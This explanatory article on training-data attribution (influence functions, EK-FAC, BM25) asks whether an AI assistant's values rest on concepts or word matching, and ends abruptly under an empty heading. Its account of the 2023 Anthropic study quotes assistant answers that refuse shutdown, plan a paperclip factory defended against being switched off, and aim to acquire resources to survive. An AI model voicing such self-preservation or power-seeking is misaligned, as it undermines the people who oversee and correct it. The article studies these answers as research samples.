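# Training-data attribution and whether an AI assistant's values rest on abstract concepts or surface matching

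## How an assistant's answer is traced to its training data

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples made a machine-learning model more likely to behave in a particular way. A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. The behavior studied in such a model is usually its answer to a prompt, and researchers call the prompt and answer together the query. An attribution method gives every training document an influence score for that query, and a high score means the document is estimated to have made the answer more likely.

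Developers use these scores to debug models and choose training data. The scores have also become evidence in a dispute over whether the values an AI assistant expresses rest on abstract concepts or on matching surface wording. Talking with the assistant more does little to settle the dispute, because both explanations can predict the same replies.

### Two explanations of one caring answer

OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains a good example of an assistant's answer. A user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The sample reply thanks the user, says the AI is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and adds that "you deserve connection with others too". It then asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

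Most readers would call that answer caring, and there are two possible explanations for it. One is surface matching, in which the model generalizes from shared words or phrases. It met many sentences like these during training, close to prompts about loneliness, and now reproduces them with small changes. The other is abstract generalization, in which the model generalizes from shared meaning, theme or procedure even when the words differ. In this case, training left the model with something that works as a concept of another person's welfare, and the model applied that concept to this user.

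People who build AI assistants take seriously both the idea that an assistant's values rest on surface matching and the idea that they rest on abstract concepts. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the view that assistants "narrowly pattern-match user inputs to training data" and argue for a different one. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This is closer to the abstract-concept explanation, since a character's traits should carry over to situations whose wording the model never saw.

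The two accounts differ on which documents matter. If surface matching produced the reply, the highest-ranked documents should be ones that share words with the query, such as helpline leaflets, advice columns and transcripts of other chatbots, with phrases like "real people" or "you deserve" near a mention of loneliness. A short story in which a neighbor persuades a widower to come to dinner should score close to zero if it uses none of those phrases. Rewording the prompt should also change the ranking.

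If a concept of welfare produced the reply, the story about the widower should rank near the top, and so should a similar passage in another language. A phone company's page about a better "connection" should fall out of the top results, however many words it shares with the reply. Paraphrasing the query should also leave the ranking mostly unchanged.

Most documents cannot separate the accounts, because texts about caring for lonely people tend to use the same vocabulary. Documents that match the answer in only wording or only meaning are more informative. But according to *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of attribution methods, a high score may come from some other feature that the document happens to share with the query. The accounts are also compatible. The opening thanks could be a stock phrase, while the turn toward other people could come from something more general.

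Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used training data to separate two such explanations. They compared two image classifiers on a set with 900 training pictures of dogs and 900 of fish, and picked a test photo of a fish that both labeled correctly, so the labels did not distinguish the classifiers. The first was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, which here compared raw pixels. Training images far from the test photo in pixel terms had almost no influence on its answer, while nearby fish mostly helped and nearby dogs mostly hurt. The second was Inception, a deep network with all but its top layer frozen. Pixel distance mattered much less for Inception. Its two most helpful training images reflected the distinctive look of a clownfish, and some of the most helpful images were of dogs.

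In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. They asked whether a model's plea to a user not to shut it down is spliced together from passages in its training set or built on something richer. The most influential documents shared words with the answer in the smallest model and themes with it in the largest.

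### The stages of training

An assistant gets its behavior in stages, and a caring answer could owe something to each of them.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. The model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of general text. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its makers released all of the training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of a more selective mix and another 50 or 100 billion of long documents, depending on the size of the model.

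Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on demonstrations, which are conversations where the assistant behaves as the developer wants. Specialists can supply demonstrations for sensitive conversations. For example, more than 170 clinicians supported OpenAI's work, and their tasks included writing ideal responses to mental-health prompts.

In preference training, people or another model judges which of two responses is better, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In a variant called reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and receives a numerical reward in place of the direct comparison. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewards appropriate replies to users who mention suicide or self-harm. It defines "appropriate" using human preference data and examples it generated from its own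 thinking about Claude's ideal character.

If an assistant is matching surface patterns, their most obvious source is post-training, which consists of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In a separate post on helping people in crisis, OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to shift into supportive, empathic language. Data of that sort may well include replies that closely resemble the sample reply. Pretraining text, however, contains far more descriptions of people looking after one another, in every register.

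The training stage a study examines limits what it can establish. Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores only for pretrained models. These scores can help explain how a model learned to produce a response before fine-tuning, but they don't establish why the finished assistant gives that response rather than another.

### From a loss to an influence score

Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. A language model's loss on a document is the sum of each token's loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss depends on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training lowers the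 loss by adjusting the parameters in small steps against the gradient.

To learn what one document contributed, one could remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for every document would take too much computation for a large model. Koh and Liang brought a shortcut from robust statistics into deep learning. It uses calculus to work out how the trained model would respond to a tiny change in the document's weight in training.

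Write θ for the parameters, N for the number of training documents and L(z, θ) for the loss on document z. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ₀ that minimize the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give some document d an extra weight ε. The objective becomes

J(θ) + ε · L(d, θ)

and its minimum moves from θ₀ to a new point θ(ε). At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so for any small ε, with ∇ standing for the gradient with respect to the parameters,

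∇J(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(d, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε. The first term changes only because the parameters move, and it changes at the rate H · dθ/dε. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which expresses how strongly the training data pin down each direction in the parameters. The second term contributes ∇L(d, θ₀), plus a piece that still carries the factor ε and disappears at ε = 0. That leaves

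H · dθ/dε + ∇L(d, θ₀) = 0

and therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ · ∇L(d, θ₀)

This is the response of the optimum: the direction and speed at which the trained parameters shift as the document gains weight. Few people care about the parameters themselves, so the last step converts the shift into a change in some quantity f that depends on them. Grosse and colleagues take f to be the log-probability of the answer given the prompt. By the chain rule,

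I(d) = df/dε = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d, θ₀)

The rightmost term in the formula is the gradient of the document's loss. The minus sign reverses its direction because training moves the parameters to reduce the loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks this change in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrain the parameters, and shrinks it less elsewhere; Koh and Liang call this constraint the "resistance" of the other training points. The dot product with the gradient of f then shows whether the resulting shift makes the answer more or less likely. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the whole formula as a "Hessian-adjusted dot product" of two gradients and notes that most modern attribution methods rely on it.

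I(d) is a rate of change per unit of weight. Each document has weight 1/N in the average, so adding one more copy of d means ε = 1/N, and the predicted change in log-probability is I(d)/N. Removing a copy reverses the sign of the change. Grosse and colleagues interpret their scores on this one-copy scale. A score of 1 means one extra copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the entire answer by 1, which multiplies its probability by e, about 2.7. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a rise in probability of about 10.5 percent, and a score of −0.1 to a fall of about 9.5 percent.

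The derivation of influence estimates assumes that training reached a unique minimum. Large neural networks have no unique minimum, and developers stop training them before reaching any minimum. This is part of why influence estimates can differ from the results of real retraining. *Importance of training data points* (Rohit and Laird, 2024) explains this in a plain-language summary.

### A worked example

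Suppose a model has only two parameters and the gradient of f is (1, 1), so a small increase in either parameter raises the answer's log-probability equally. Let H be diag(8, 1), which means the training data constrain the first parameter eight times as strongly as the second. Document A shares wording with the answer and has loss gradient (−4, 0). Document B shares the answer's theme and has loss gradient (0, −2).

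| Document | Loss gradient | Score without the Hessian | Score with the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (shared wording) | (−4, 0) | 4 | 0.5 |
| B (shared theme) | (0, −2) | 2 | 2 |

Without the Hessian, the score is the dot product of the two gradients with its sign reversed, which gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 2. Including the Hessian divides A's score by 8 and B's by 1, so B then ranks higher, with 2 to A's 0.5.

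One can check this without the formula. Let x and y be small shifts in the two parameters. Near the optimum, the average loss rises by 4x² + y²/2. Extra weight ε on document A adds −4εx to the loss, which moves the minimum to x = ε/2. Extra weight ε on document B adds −2εy, which moves the minimum to y = 2ε. Document A's gradient is twice as large, but its parameter moves only a quarter as far because the loss on the other documents rises more steeply along x.

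The labels are illustrative and could be swapped, since the mathematics doesn't tie shared wording to high curvature or shared themes to low curvature. The example shows how much the ranking depends on the curvature term. If the first parameter's curvature were h instead of 8, document A would score 4/h and rank first for any h below 2. A researcher who underestimated that curvature by a factor of more than four would therefore report the opposite kind of generalization.

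### What EK-FAC approximates

A real model's Hessian is too large to write down, let alone invert. For a model with a billion parameters, it has a billion times a billion entries. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) replaces it with an approximation that takes little computation to invert.

The approximation first treats the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters, which removes negative curvature. It then ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block of the curvature matrix. Within each layer, it assumes that the incoming signals are statistically independent of the gradients coming back from the output side, so the layer's block factors into two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block would have 16 trillion entries, while the two factors have 17 million in total.

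The steps so far are the older K-FAC method. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC found but measures from data how strongly the loss curves along each one. In the worked example, it remeasures the 8 and the 1 but doesn't check whether the two axes were the right ones.

Users of the method also add a constant, called the damping, to every curvature value to keep the inversion stable. Damping moves the ranking back toward the one given by the plain dot product. In the example, a constant above 6 would put document A first again. Grosse and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. Here that would be 0.45, and B would stay ahead by about 1.38 to 0.47.

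*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested these shortcuts one at a time on networks that classify 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits. The networks were small enough to retrain about 5,000 times per setting as a check. Closer approximations to the Hessian generally gave scores that better predicted the results of retraining. EK-FAC did better than K-FAC, but worse than a version that treated layers separately without splitting each block into factors. In one typical setting, 58 percent of the total approximation error came from K-FAC's wrong curvature values, which EK-FAC corrects, and another 27 percent came from the factoring, which EK-FAC keeps. Errors grew with the depth of the network, which is slightly worrying for work on language models, but these networks were tiny and had no attention layers, so the percentages may not carry over.

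EK-FAC is still a common choice. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), for example, uses it as a practical trade-off between compute and accuracy.

### Cheaper options: gradient similarity and BM25

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to leave out the Hessian. Gradient similarity does this by comparing the query's gradient directly with the document's, using either their dot product or the angle between them. In the worked example, this is the method that ranks document A first. When Grosse and colleagues tried the dot product on an 810-million-parameter model, the results matched their reference calculation less well than EK-FAC's did, and the top-ranked documents had no noticeable relationship to the query.

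BM25 is cheaper still, because it never looks at the model. It is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, with rare words counting for more. In the variant that Grosse and colleagues used, a token that appears in n of C documents has the weight

log((C − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1)

and a document's score is the sum of the weights of the tokens it shares with the query. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in ten of them weighs about 11.5 and a word found in half of them about 0.7. The team used this to narrow the training set to 10,000 candidates per query in some experiments, and warned that such a filter hides the cases where a model generalizes between texts with few words in common.

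BM25 measures only surface overlap, so it also helps compare the two explanations of the caring answer. If the answer rests on abstract concepts, some documents should rank high on influence but low on BM25. If the two rankings largely coincide, surface matching is the simpler explanation.

However, the comparison is only as reliable as the influence ranking. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so that the model could have learned the answers only from their documents. They then tested how well each method found those documents. EK-FAC recovered 70 percent of them when each fact had one document, and 45 percent when each fact had fifty differently worded documents. BM25 did well throughout because the made-up function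 names were distinctive search terms. Adding decoy documents that had the same format as the question but concerned other functions lowered EK-FAC's results and reduced those of TRAK, another gradient-based method, to nearly zero. Documents that only look like the question may therefore rank highly because of a weakness in the method, so their rank is weak evidence that the model itself relies on surface resemblance.

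BM25 succeeds here in large part because of those unusual names, which a conversation about loneliness would not contain. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark covering several practical uses of attribution, found that no method performs best on every task and that simple baselines are sometimes good enough.

Yu and colleagues also traced part of the problem to the loss. When a model predicts a token with probability p, the token's gradient carries a factor of 1 − p, so at p = 0.99 only a hundredth of the signal is left. Using a loss without this factor, and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, raised the share of correct documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points. Trained models predict stock phrases of comfort with confidence. A standard influence ranking may therefore understate the influence of documents that would support the surface-matching account, and a list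 of thematic matches is weaker evidence for a concept of welfare than it looks.

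## Thematically related documents in larger models: the 2023 Anthropic study

The claim that larger models generalize through concepts comes from a study of four Anthropic models by Grosse and colleagues. They ranked millions of training passages by their estimated influence on particular answers, then compared the rankings across model sizes. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a short summary of the study, describes thematic matches between passages and answers as "a sign that the model has acquired higher-level concepts or representations".

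### How the team searched the training data

The models had 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and none had gone through post-training. Many of the answers came from an assistant that Anthropic had fine-tuned from a larger model than any of these, so the team was measuring what made those answers more likely in models that had not written them. Because the patterns changed so much with model size, Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far their conclusions apply to the assistant's own model.

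The appendix contains 29 queries. Most are simple facts, famous quotations, translations, or problems in mathematics, physics and programming. In six others, the assistant talks about its own goals or plays a character. The two closest to a question about values are a refusal to be shut down and a refusal to accept some harm in exchange for more helpfulness. In another, the assistant explains that its objective is to help people. The team published the distribution of influence scores for that answer but none of the influential passages, so readers can't examine what influenced the most ordinary expression of helpfulness in the set.

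Each candidate passage was 512 tokens of pretraining text. The team first tried using BM25 to filter passages by word overlap, but Grosse (2023) called this unworkable in a talk later that year, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*. The team instead searched unfiltered text and saved computation by comparing each passage's gradient with about 50 queries at once.

The team still used the filtered results to decide how many unfiltered passages to scan. For each query, it estimated how many it would need to find ten as influential as the top ten filtered ones. About 5 million was enough for most queries, and the team scanned at least 10 million. That is still a fraction of the pretraining data, so the scan probably missed some passages that were more influential.

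### The refusal to be shut down

In the "shutdown" query, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant declines, saying that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning", that it enjoys living, and that it wants to go on for as long as possible.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages all share short strings of tokens with this exchange, but few relate to its meaning. The top passage is a history of the Anglican church in the American colonies, whose congregations had grown used to "existing under their own authority". The next is a news report on an Israeli coalition government that, in the reporter's view, has no right to "continue existing". Lower-ranked passages include one about stock-market colleges that want to continue existing and a page of spam comments about cannabis oil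 that contains the phrase "as long as".

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage comes from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. The computer Hal counts down to an engine firing that will take the crew away from him. One of the crew suspects that Hal is lonely, and Hal asks why they can't stay. Grosse pointed out in his talk that Hal shows humanlike motives in this scene but isn't resisting shutdown. The second passage, which involves no machine, describes a man dying of thirst in a desert. He is too weak to crawl away from a snake, and he drinks wiper fluid to get his voice back. Grosse and colleagues call this a striking case of abstract generalization, from a human's survival instinct to an AI's.

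The desert story is the study's best single piece of evidence that a concept was involved, since it shares so little wording with the query. The team's usual method of dividing a score among tokens highlighted uninformative words in the story, such as "he" and "well". A different calculation, which estimates the effect of removing each token as a prediction target, highlighted "monster" and "anything to drink". Those words fit the survival reading better, but they can't confirm it because the result depends on which calculation is used.

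The large model's top ten passages are more mixed than the first two. Four feature machines that converse: Hal, a script of chatbot replies, a household AI that won't let its owner out to buy a takeaway, and a comment thread with a machine from space. Two others, the desert story and a scene in which aliens consider exterminating humanity, concern survival. The remaining four are a dialogue among geometric shapes, a blog post about jihadist movements, an anecdote about a truck nobody paid for, and a legal argument about organ donation and abortion.

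Some of these passages also share wording with the query. The alien scene contains "continue existing", a phrase that appeared throughout the small model's list. The blog post doesn't share the query's theme, but it contains "dependence on the continuation", and the assistant said its existence "depends on the continuation" of the experiment. The legal argument and the assistant's answer both contain "do not consent". In the alien scene and the legal argument, the shared phrase comes with a related theme, so these two passages can't be used to tell whether the wording or the theme produced the influence.

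The chatbot script raises a different problem, because it is on the same topic as the assistant's answer but takes nearly the opposite attitude. The chatbot denies feeling fear, anger or worry, while the assistant professes to enjoy life. A passage can therefore rank highly because it is about AIs discussing their feelings, whatever feelings they report. Since a value is an attitude toward a topic, this is a serious limitation for a question about values.

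### The refusal to trade harm for helpfulness

In the "trade" query, a user says the assistant has separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness module proposes a deal in which it can give a very helpful but slightly harmful answer now, and the harmlessness module can give a very harmless but slightly unhelpful one next time. The assistant calls this a terrible idea that "encourages a race to the bottom". It recommends explicit constraints on harm instead and says no AI system should make such a deal.

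For the smallest model, Grosse and colleagues show a comment about parody and information overload (score 0.681), whose visible connection with the query is the phrase "race to the bottom". For the largest model, they show a passage about designing objectives for an AI agent (score 0.126). Its main example is a cleaning robot that damages a floor while trying out a wire brush, and the passage also covers ways to keep such a robot from doing harm as it explores.

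On the one-copy scale, a score of 0.681 means another copy of the parody comment would nearly double the probability of the whole answer. A score of 0.126 means a rise of about 13 percent. The largest model has lower scores on nearly every query the team reports at both sizes, so the thematic passages are its strongest influences but have weak effects in absolute terms.

The team also hired crowdworkers to describe the six highest-scoring passages for this query. Their descriptions are more informative than the two passages shown.

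| Rank | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allusions in the Book of Revelation (0.790) | A cleaning robot meeting unfamiliar things (0.126) |
| 2 | Entertainment as a "race to the bottom", then Star Wars (0.681) | A hired internet troll's story (0.099) |
| 3 | Facial recognition, AI and authoritarian governments (0.580) | Misconceptions about beneficial AI (0.099) |
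| 4 | Film listings, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* (0.505) | Emissions trading (0.088) |
| 5 | Barack Obama's politics (0.496) | A slug that believes it is a snail without a shell (0.086) |
| 6 | Spanish party politics (0.488) | Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on AI development (0.084) |

Three of the large model's six passages are about making AI safe or beneficial, compared with at most one of the small model's. The one candidate, a passage on facial recognition, also contains the idea of a race to the bottom, so it matches on both wording and theme. The 6.4-billion-parameter model's list isn't clearly intermediate between the two. It starts with an article on commercial uses of AI, followed by passages on herpes viruses, self-help, a baby monitor, a doctor's work with drug companies and the ketogenic diet.

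The comparison supports a shift toward AI safety as a topic. It gives less support to the idea that the large model draws on a principle about refusing harmful bargains. None of the large model's six passages, as the researchers describe them, shows anyone turning down a deal on moral grounds. The only passage about trades concerns pollution permits, and the user's message contains the word "trade". The robot passage also shares some words with the answer, including "explicit", "harm" and "reward". The researchers don't report word overlap for each model size, so any estimate of the shift's size depends on how one reads the passages.

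### Parody, paperclips and plain facts

The same contrast between small and large models appears in queries that have little to do with values. In one, a user invents a medical condition that requires false answers and asks who leads Canada. The assistant replies that Justin Bieber does, and that he made Nickelback the official government band and replaced hockey with "ball-in-a-cup". For the smallest model, all the top 50 passages contain keywords such as "Nickelback". For the largest, the top 50 include political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. This result is more convincing than a single matched pair because it covers 50 passages at each size and the theme is a style of writing with no fixed vocabulary.

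Another user asks for a plan to make many paperclips and tells the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent. The assistant's plan includes defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. The small model's top passage is mostly the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. The large model's list is almost all writing about the dangers of powerful AI, and much of it discusses an old thought experiment in which an AI turns everything into paperclips. Grosse and colleagues read such lists as evidence that the assistant was imitating descriptions of misaligned AIs.

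Grosse said in his talk that when someone asked the assistant the same question about staplers instead of paperclips, it didn't give this sort of plan. The behavior depended on one particular word, even though the influential passages were thematically related to the query. People usually want a value to carry over to cases with different wording, and a list of thematically related passages doesn't establish that the behavior will do so. Testing that requires changing the query.

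For simple factual queries, the top passages shared words with the query at every model size. For a query stating that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, the top passages for both the smallest and the largest model contained the name of the index. Grosse and colleagues report that the top 100 passages for such queries often contain the information needed to complete the fact, whatever the model's size. This is a reasonable way to learn a name, since a passage related only by theme wouldn't supply it. It also means that a large model doesn't generalize abstractly for every query.

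### English passages and Korean queries

The translation test best separates meaning from wording. The team took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown query at each model size, translated the query and its answer into Korean and Turkish, and measured how much the same passages influenced the translated versions. It did the same for a query stating that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen.

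In the 810-million-parameter model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translations. Their influence increased with model size, and Grosse described it as just as strong across languages as within English for the shutdown query at 52 billion parameters. A Korean sentence about wanting to exist shares essentially no tokens with an English novel, so if word matching had produced the large model's scores, translation should have removed most of the influence.

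This evidence has limits. The labels "Human" and "Assistant" stayed in English in the translated shutdown prompts, so part of the dialogue format could still match. The published charts show only the ten selected passages, with no random English text for comparison. The team also ran this test on only two queries, one of them a fact about water. The growth of cross-lingual influence with model size is therefore evidence of shared representations in general, and a representation of survival would be one example. Those representations are also limited, since the team found that influence on simple facts nearly disappeared when a passage gave the same information in reverse order.

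### Which layers carry the thematic influence

EK-FAC treats each layer separately, so an influence score is the sum of the layers' contributions, and the team could examine each one. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the contributions were spread almost evenly across the layers when averaged over 50 queries with 500 passages each.

Influence was spread less evenly across the layers for individual queries. Queries involving famous quotations and simple facts had most of their influence in the upper layers, near the model's output, while those involving mathematics, programming and translation had most of it in the middle layers. Influence for the role-playing queries was also concentrated in the middle, with some at both ends.

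The team then recalculated the rankings using only a third of the layers at a time. In one query, the assistant says it aims to become superintelligent and acquire resources "in order to survive and thrive". With only the upper layers, the top passage was a management text about organizations that innovate fast enough to "survive and thrive". With only the lower layers, it was an article that mentions fake superintelligent video. With only the middle layers, it was an essay arguing that a machine sent to fetch coffee would have reason to disable its off switch. The inflation query gave a similar result, as the middle layers ranked highly a passage on several economic indicators that never names the Consumer Price Index.

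This suggests that one ranking can combine two kinds of generalization, with layers near the input and output handling wording and the middle layers handling themes. That is consistent with an answer that draws partly on stock phrases and partly on concepts. However, the recalculation covered only the 10,000 passages that ranked highest when the team used every layer. It also shows where training on a passage would change the model, not whether the middle layers contain a concept that the model uses when it answers.

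### Exact copies and many small contributions

The team tested whether influence functions can detect copying, because a method that missed it would make any model look abstract. The test used six famous passages, including the opening of *Anna Karenina* and part of the Gettysburg Address. The team gave the models the beginning of each passage and treated the continuation as the answer. At every model size the team examined, the 100 most influential training passages all contained near-identical text.

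So the method does find copies when they exist. The team then looked for copying in the assistant's ordinary answers, this time using the word-overlap filter, since a copied sentence would share many words with its source. Apart from the famous passages, they found no clear case of a copied sentence or of a paragraph that followed the same sequence of ideas. This makes wholesale recitation unlikely, but it does not rule out surface matching on a smaller scale, where a model assembles an answer from phrases of a few words each. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed subtler memorization.

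The spread of the scores is also evidence against recitation. When the team fitted curves to the top 500 scores from a scan of 5 million passages, a power law usually fitted best. Under a power law, each doubling of the score cuts the number of passages by the same factor. The shutdown query had an exponent of 2.28 and, according to the team, an infinite standard deviation. Together these imply that about 41 percent of the passages above any given score in the tail are also above twice that score. Very influential passages are rare, but much less rare than they would be under a bell curve. A statistical test rejected the power law for two of eight queries, including the assistant's statement that its objective is to help people.

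In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The team calls this measure crude because it leaves out negative scores, so it doesn't separate real influence from random contributions that would cancel out. In a scan of 10 million passages, 1 percent is still 100,000 passages. In the 52-billion-parameter model, no passage scored above 1 for any of the eight queries, while the log-probability of a full answer is many times larger in magnitude.

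An answer therefore draws on many passages, each with a small effect. The ten published for the shutdown query are the most influential that the team found. Nobody has read the other 99,990 in the top 1 percent, and they could be more or less thematic than these ten.

### How the study's choices may have shaped the result

Before choosing passages to display, the team set some aside as spurious. It had noticed that passages whose influence came from very few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. To detect them, it listed the contribution of each token in a passage and computed

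‖a‖₂ / ‖a‖₁

where a is the list, ‖a‖₂ is the square root of the sum of its squares and ‖a‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. It marked a passage as spurious if the ratio was above 2/3. If n tokens contribute equally and the others contribute nothing, the ratio is 1/√n. That gives 1 for one token, 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three. The rule thus removes passages that owe their influence to one or two tokens and keeps those that match on a longer phrase, such as "race to the bottom".

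Surface matching predicts matches on a single shared word, but these would also look irrelevant to a human reader, so the filter could have removed some of the evidence for surface matching. Grosse and colleagues say it remains to be determined whether the removed passages reflect an error in the algorithm or genuine influence. The filter can't easily explain the whole contrast between the small and large models, because it was applied at every size and word matches still dominated the small model's lists. It could still make the large model look more thematic than its unfiltered ranking would.

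The crowdworkers' descriptions show part of that unfiltered ranking. For the query about the first president of the United States, the 52-billion-parameter model's top passage is about the television series *Doctor Who*, and the only connection a worker found was the word "first". Passages stating that George Washington was the first president come fifth and sixth. The smallest model's list is more relevant for this query, with passages that mention Washington in the top three places.

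The team chose many of its examples by hand. For the paperclip query, the main text shows the large model's fourth-ranked passage, and for a piece of search code, it shows the passage ranked third after filtering. The team disclosed these choices and printed the skipped passages in an appendix. Some of the skipped paperclip passages fit the theme better than others. One is about a game in which the player is a paperclip-making AI, and another is about whether people live in a computer simulation.

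The crowdworker study was the only check by outsiders. It covered 126 passages, six for each combination of seven queries and three model sizes. Only the trade query was about an assistant's values, and the shutdown query was not included. The workers found most of the passages relevant, but their instructions told them that the passages may have influenced the chatbot and that some connections might be subtle. One worker linked an arithmetic problem about babysitting wages to a page of JavaScript because the code contained dollar signs. Another linked a question about a bullet to an article on photography because photographers take "shots". Since the workers saw no random passages, there is no way to know how often they would have found a connection by chance.

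The scores themselves may also be inaccurate. For the babysitting sum, the smallest model's top passage was about a German politician and scored 9.924. Taken literally, this means one more copy of that article would multiply the probability of the correct working by about 20,000. An error in the estimate is a much better explanation. The team checked its scores against a more exact calculation only on networks of up to 810 million parameters, and it used an extra approximation to save memory on the 52-billion-parameter model. If the accuracy of the scores varies with model size, the method could account for some of the difference between the lists.

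Another possible explanation is that confidently predicted tokens produce weak gradients, as Yu and colleagues pointed out. Larger models predict common phrases with more confidence, so a passage containing "race to the bottom" would tend to lose influence as models grow, even if the phrase still mattered to the answer. Passages with less predictable wording would then replace it among the most influential. The Korean and Turkish results are harder to explain this way, because the same English passages gained influence on queries translated into those languages.

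Finally, the calculation covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's representation separately. It treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. The MLP layers hold most of the parameters, and earlier work had located factual knowledge there, but Grosse and colleagues expected to miss some patterns of influence. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) gives some idea of what attention could add. Its experiments used influence scores from different layers to filter bad examples out of training sets, then measured the accuracy of models trained on the remaining data. Early and middle attention layers gave the best results on most tasks. Removing bad training labels is very different from explaining a plea for survival, so these results don't show whether including attention would have added word matches or thematic ones.

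### Whether small and large models learn from different data

If large models draw on different documents than small models do, a change in the training data should affect the two differently. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this by training models of several sizes on each of ten datasets and comparing their losses on six collections of test text. Some of the datasets came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and others were built by data-selection methods.

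When the training set changed, the losses of small and large models mostly rose and fell together. The pattern was similar for a model with 57 million parameters and one with 760 million, though the smaller model used 175 times less computation. The agreement was high on four of the six test collections and weaker on the other two, which were question-answering data. In a separate experiment, the most helpful and most harmful training pictures for a given image generally overlapped across image classifiers of different widths.

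The finding by Khaddaj and colleagues partly counts against the 2023 result. They retrained their language models, which avoids the approximations in an influence score. However, their largest language model was smaller than the smallest one in the Anthropic study, where even the 6.4-billion-parameter model produced few thematic passages for the trade query. They also compared whole training sets, so two models' losses could move together even if one benefited from a collection of novels because of its phrases and the other because of its plots.

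Influence studies of grammar published in 2026 do not settle the question. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used a model with 67 million parameters and cites both findings in discussing whether its results would hold for larger models. The method may remain valid at that scale, but the influential sentences could well share fewer words with the query. *Under the Influence* gives some support to the 2023 finding. For some constructions, such as the link between "herself" and the noun it refers to, more examples of related structures appeared with larger training runs. Both studies used far smaller models than the one that produced the desert story, and neither examined anything resembling a value.

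## The same meaning in a different order or wording

Passages from a real training set differ from a query in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affected a passage's influence score. Grosse and colleagues therefore also wrote their own sentences and calculated how much influence each would have if added to the training data. This let them change a sentence's form while keeping its meaning fixed. Rewording a fact made little difference to its influence, but reversing the order of its parts removed most of that influence.

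### An invented president

The idea came from a query about the first president of the United States. In influential passages that name George Washington, a phrase like "first President of the United States" consistently came before his name. To test whether this order mattered, the team invented a fact no model could already know: "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff." The prompt ended at "was", and only the tokens of the name counted as the answer.

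Sentences that reworded the fact kept their influence as long as the name came after the description. Changing the meaning lowered the influence, and removing the name reduced it to nearly zero, about the same as for irrelevant sentences. These results fit the abstract-concept explanation quite well, since the influence carried over to several wordings of the same fact.

"Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less influence than sentences that put the description before the name, though it means the same thing. Deleting the description from reversed sentences like this one barely changed their influence scores, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Such a sentence would make the model somewhat more likely to write "Zorald Pfaff", without connecting him to the presidency. The pattern was the same for an invented substance called Gleem, made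 of "hydrogenium and oxium", and similar for real facts.

Order also mattered for translation. One query was an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by a Mandarin version. Most of the 100 passages that influenced it most also had English followed by Mandarin. The team reports that swapping the two languages in these passages cut their influence by at least a factor of ten. In the printed example, from the 52-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.116 to 0.030, about a factor of four. But a similar passage with no English scored 0.020. Subtracting that as a rough baseline leaves 0.096 for the original order and 0.010 for the reverse, which is close to the tenfold drop.

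In the same model, English passages strongly influenced queries translated in full into Korean and Turkish, but those translations kept the parts of each query in the same order. A large model can apparently share representations between languages and still learn an association in only one direction.

### Why the order could matter

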